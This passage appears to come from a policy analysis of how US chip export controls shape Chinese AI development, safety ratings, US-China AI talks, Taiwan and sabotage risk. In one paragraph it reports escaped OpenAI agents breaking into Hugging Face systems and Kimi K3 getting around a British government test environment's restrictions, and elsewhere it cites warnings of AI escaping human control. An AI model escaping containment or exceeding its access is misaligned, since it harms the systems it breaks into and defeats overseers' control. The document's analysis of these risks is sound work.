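The value of d is hard to measure because the chip shortage and the rush to catch up began at almost the same time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022: the American export controls in October and OpenAI's breakthrough with ChatGPT a month later.

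DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known case of a model designed around scarce computing. The company trained it in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China with slower links between them to comply with the controls. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The company's 2025 paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explains that its engineers limited how many machines could share the work on any one token, so that less data had to cross slow connections. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which takes less computing and memory.

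The limit on machines was clearly a response to the hardware. The controls probably had less influence on the other savings, since American laboratories were already building models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and any company has reason to cut costs. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its competitors could copy them and keep their lead.

These savings still matter for an AI agreement. Training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold that Belfield cites. If outsiders learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, members will have to lower their thresholds to cover them, and many more training runs will need inspection.

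Alvin Graylin, in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls China's computing shortage a managed condition rather than a crisis. Developers still want better chips, and one effect of the shortage is that their engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Some of those engineers might otherwise have worked on safety, though they might just as easily have made models more capable.

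By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at acting as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But Xiang Ligang told Tao in November that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time because large training clusters cost so much. Denial seems to have slowed China, but it is unclear by how many months.

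### Safety practice at Chinese developers

Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The highest possible score was 4.3.

| Company | Subject to US chip controls on China | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | C+ | C | 2.28 |
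| Google DeepMind | No | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework stating which risks the company tests for and what it would do if it found them. That fits the theory that excluded developers skip safety work, but xAI and Mistral can buy the best chips and scored just as badly, and OpenAI's grade fell over the same months as DeepSeek's. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may miss precautions that Chinese companies take in private.

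The Chinese companies' habits also seem to depend heavily on their government. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the companies for leaving long-term dangers to the authorities. China's cyberspace regulator first described AI escaping human control as a possible future risk in September 2024, and expanded the scenario a year later. In May 2026 it issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

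Some Chinese developers became more careful while the controls were tightening. Concordia AI reports a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's use for offensive hacking, all in September and October 2026. However, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them by 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

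Accidents have also involved models from both groups. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face staff used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

The index has clearer evidence that competition makes the leading companies less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. They aren't yet willing to slow down, despite their home country's large advantage in chips. The outcome in the table's last row, where members use their lead to become more careful, therefore requires a rule that makes them do so.

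### Warnings and talks under the controls

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the danger. Qing Yuan (2026) warns in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in its abilities) and could even threaten human survival.

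The same essay blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and "club-style" groups that bypass the United Nations. It argues that both have reduced trust between major powers and held up cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. China would gain from an end to the controls, so its complaint isn't conclusive evidence of how much harm they do. But a government that fears losing control of AI may be willing to take precautions to protect itself, even if it isn't offered chips in return.

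MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements going back years. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control. MIRI wants an international halt and chose the quotations to show that China might cooperate. Public warnings also don't commit Beijing to accepting inspectors.

US-China talks suggest that controls can delay cooperation without preventing it. According to an account from the Biden administration's side in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, China at first showed little interest in discussing AI risk, partly because it was unhappy about the controls. Beijing later changed its approach, although the controls remained, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons.

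The Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 touched only lightly on AI, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not cover American chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another exchange in November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026).

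By mid-November, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Such exchanges could make a state outside the agreement more careful without giving it chips, although some testing methods also help developers build better models.

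Denying access may still encourage rival institutions. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. If it and a Western-led club set different safety rules, a developer could choose the less strict ones. Many of the 29 may have joined for the help with AI that China has promised, so it isn't clear that American controls drove them to join.

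### Taiwan's factories and the threat of sabotage

China has less to lose from attacking Taiwan if it already can't buy the advanced AI chips made there. Some analysts describe Taiwan's importance to the chip trade as a "silicon shield", because an attack would cut off China's own supplies.

Exclusion also changes who would lose most if a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories, because Nvidia depends mainly on TSMC's factories there and Huawei on SMIC's in mainland China. China would lose other important chips, but its largest disadvantage in AI would shrink within months.

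Chips are only one consideration in any Chinese decision to invade Taiwan. An invasion would risk heavy military losses, sanctions and a conflict with the United States, and China claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. Dependence on Taiwan's chips might even make its factories more tempting to seize, though they would be hard to run without foreign parts and servicing. Nobody can say with confidence how much the controls have changed the chance of an invasion, but even a small change could matter, because a war between nuclear powers might be as destructive as the AI accidents that an agreement is meant to prevent.

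Members can limit this effect by keeping their restrictions narrow. Denying China only the state-of-the-art AI chips on Belfield's list would preserve most of its trade with Taiwan, whereas banning every chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process would leave it with far less trade to lose.

An excluded state might also attack its rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any project that could give a rival lasting dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat could discourage reckless attempts to get ahead.

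An outsider has more reason to consider sabotage if the members' lead over it is larger, and it has less to lose if they deny it access. A state that rents computing or buys model access from a data centre would damage its own supply by attacking that data centre. China already regards American models as a threat. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger critical infrastructure.

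The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe might restrain members that planned to race ahead, but it could also start a war by mistake, since a government may not know whether an accident or a rival caused a failure at its data centre. Inspections could reassure an outsider that the members weren't trying to gain a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors, but only states that join can take part in inspections, so the states most likely to consider sabotage would have to rely on their spies.
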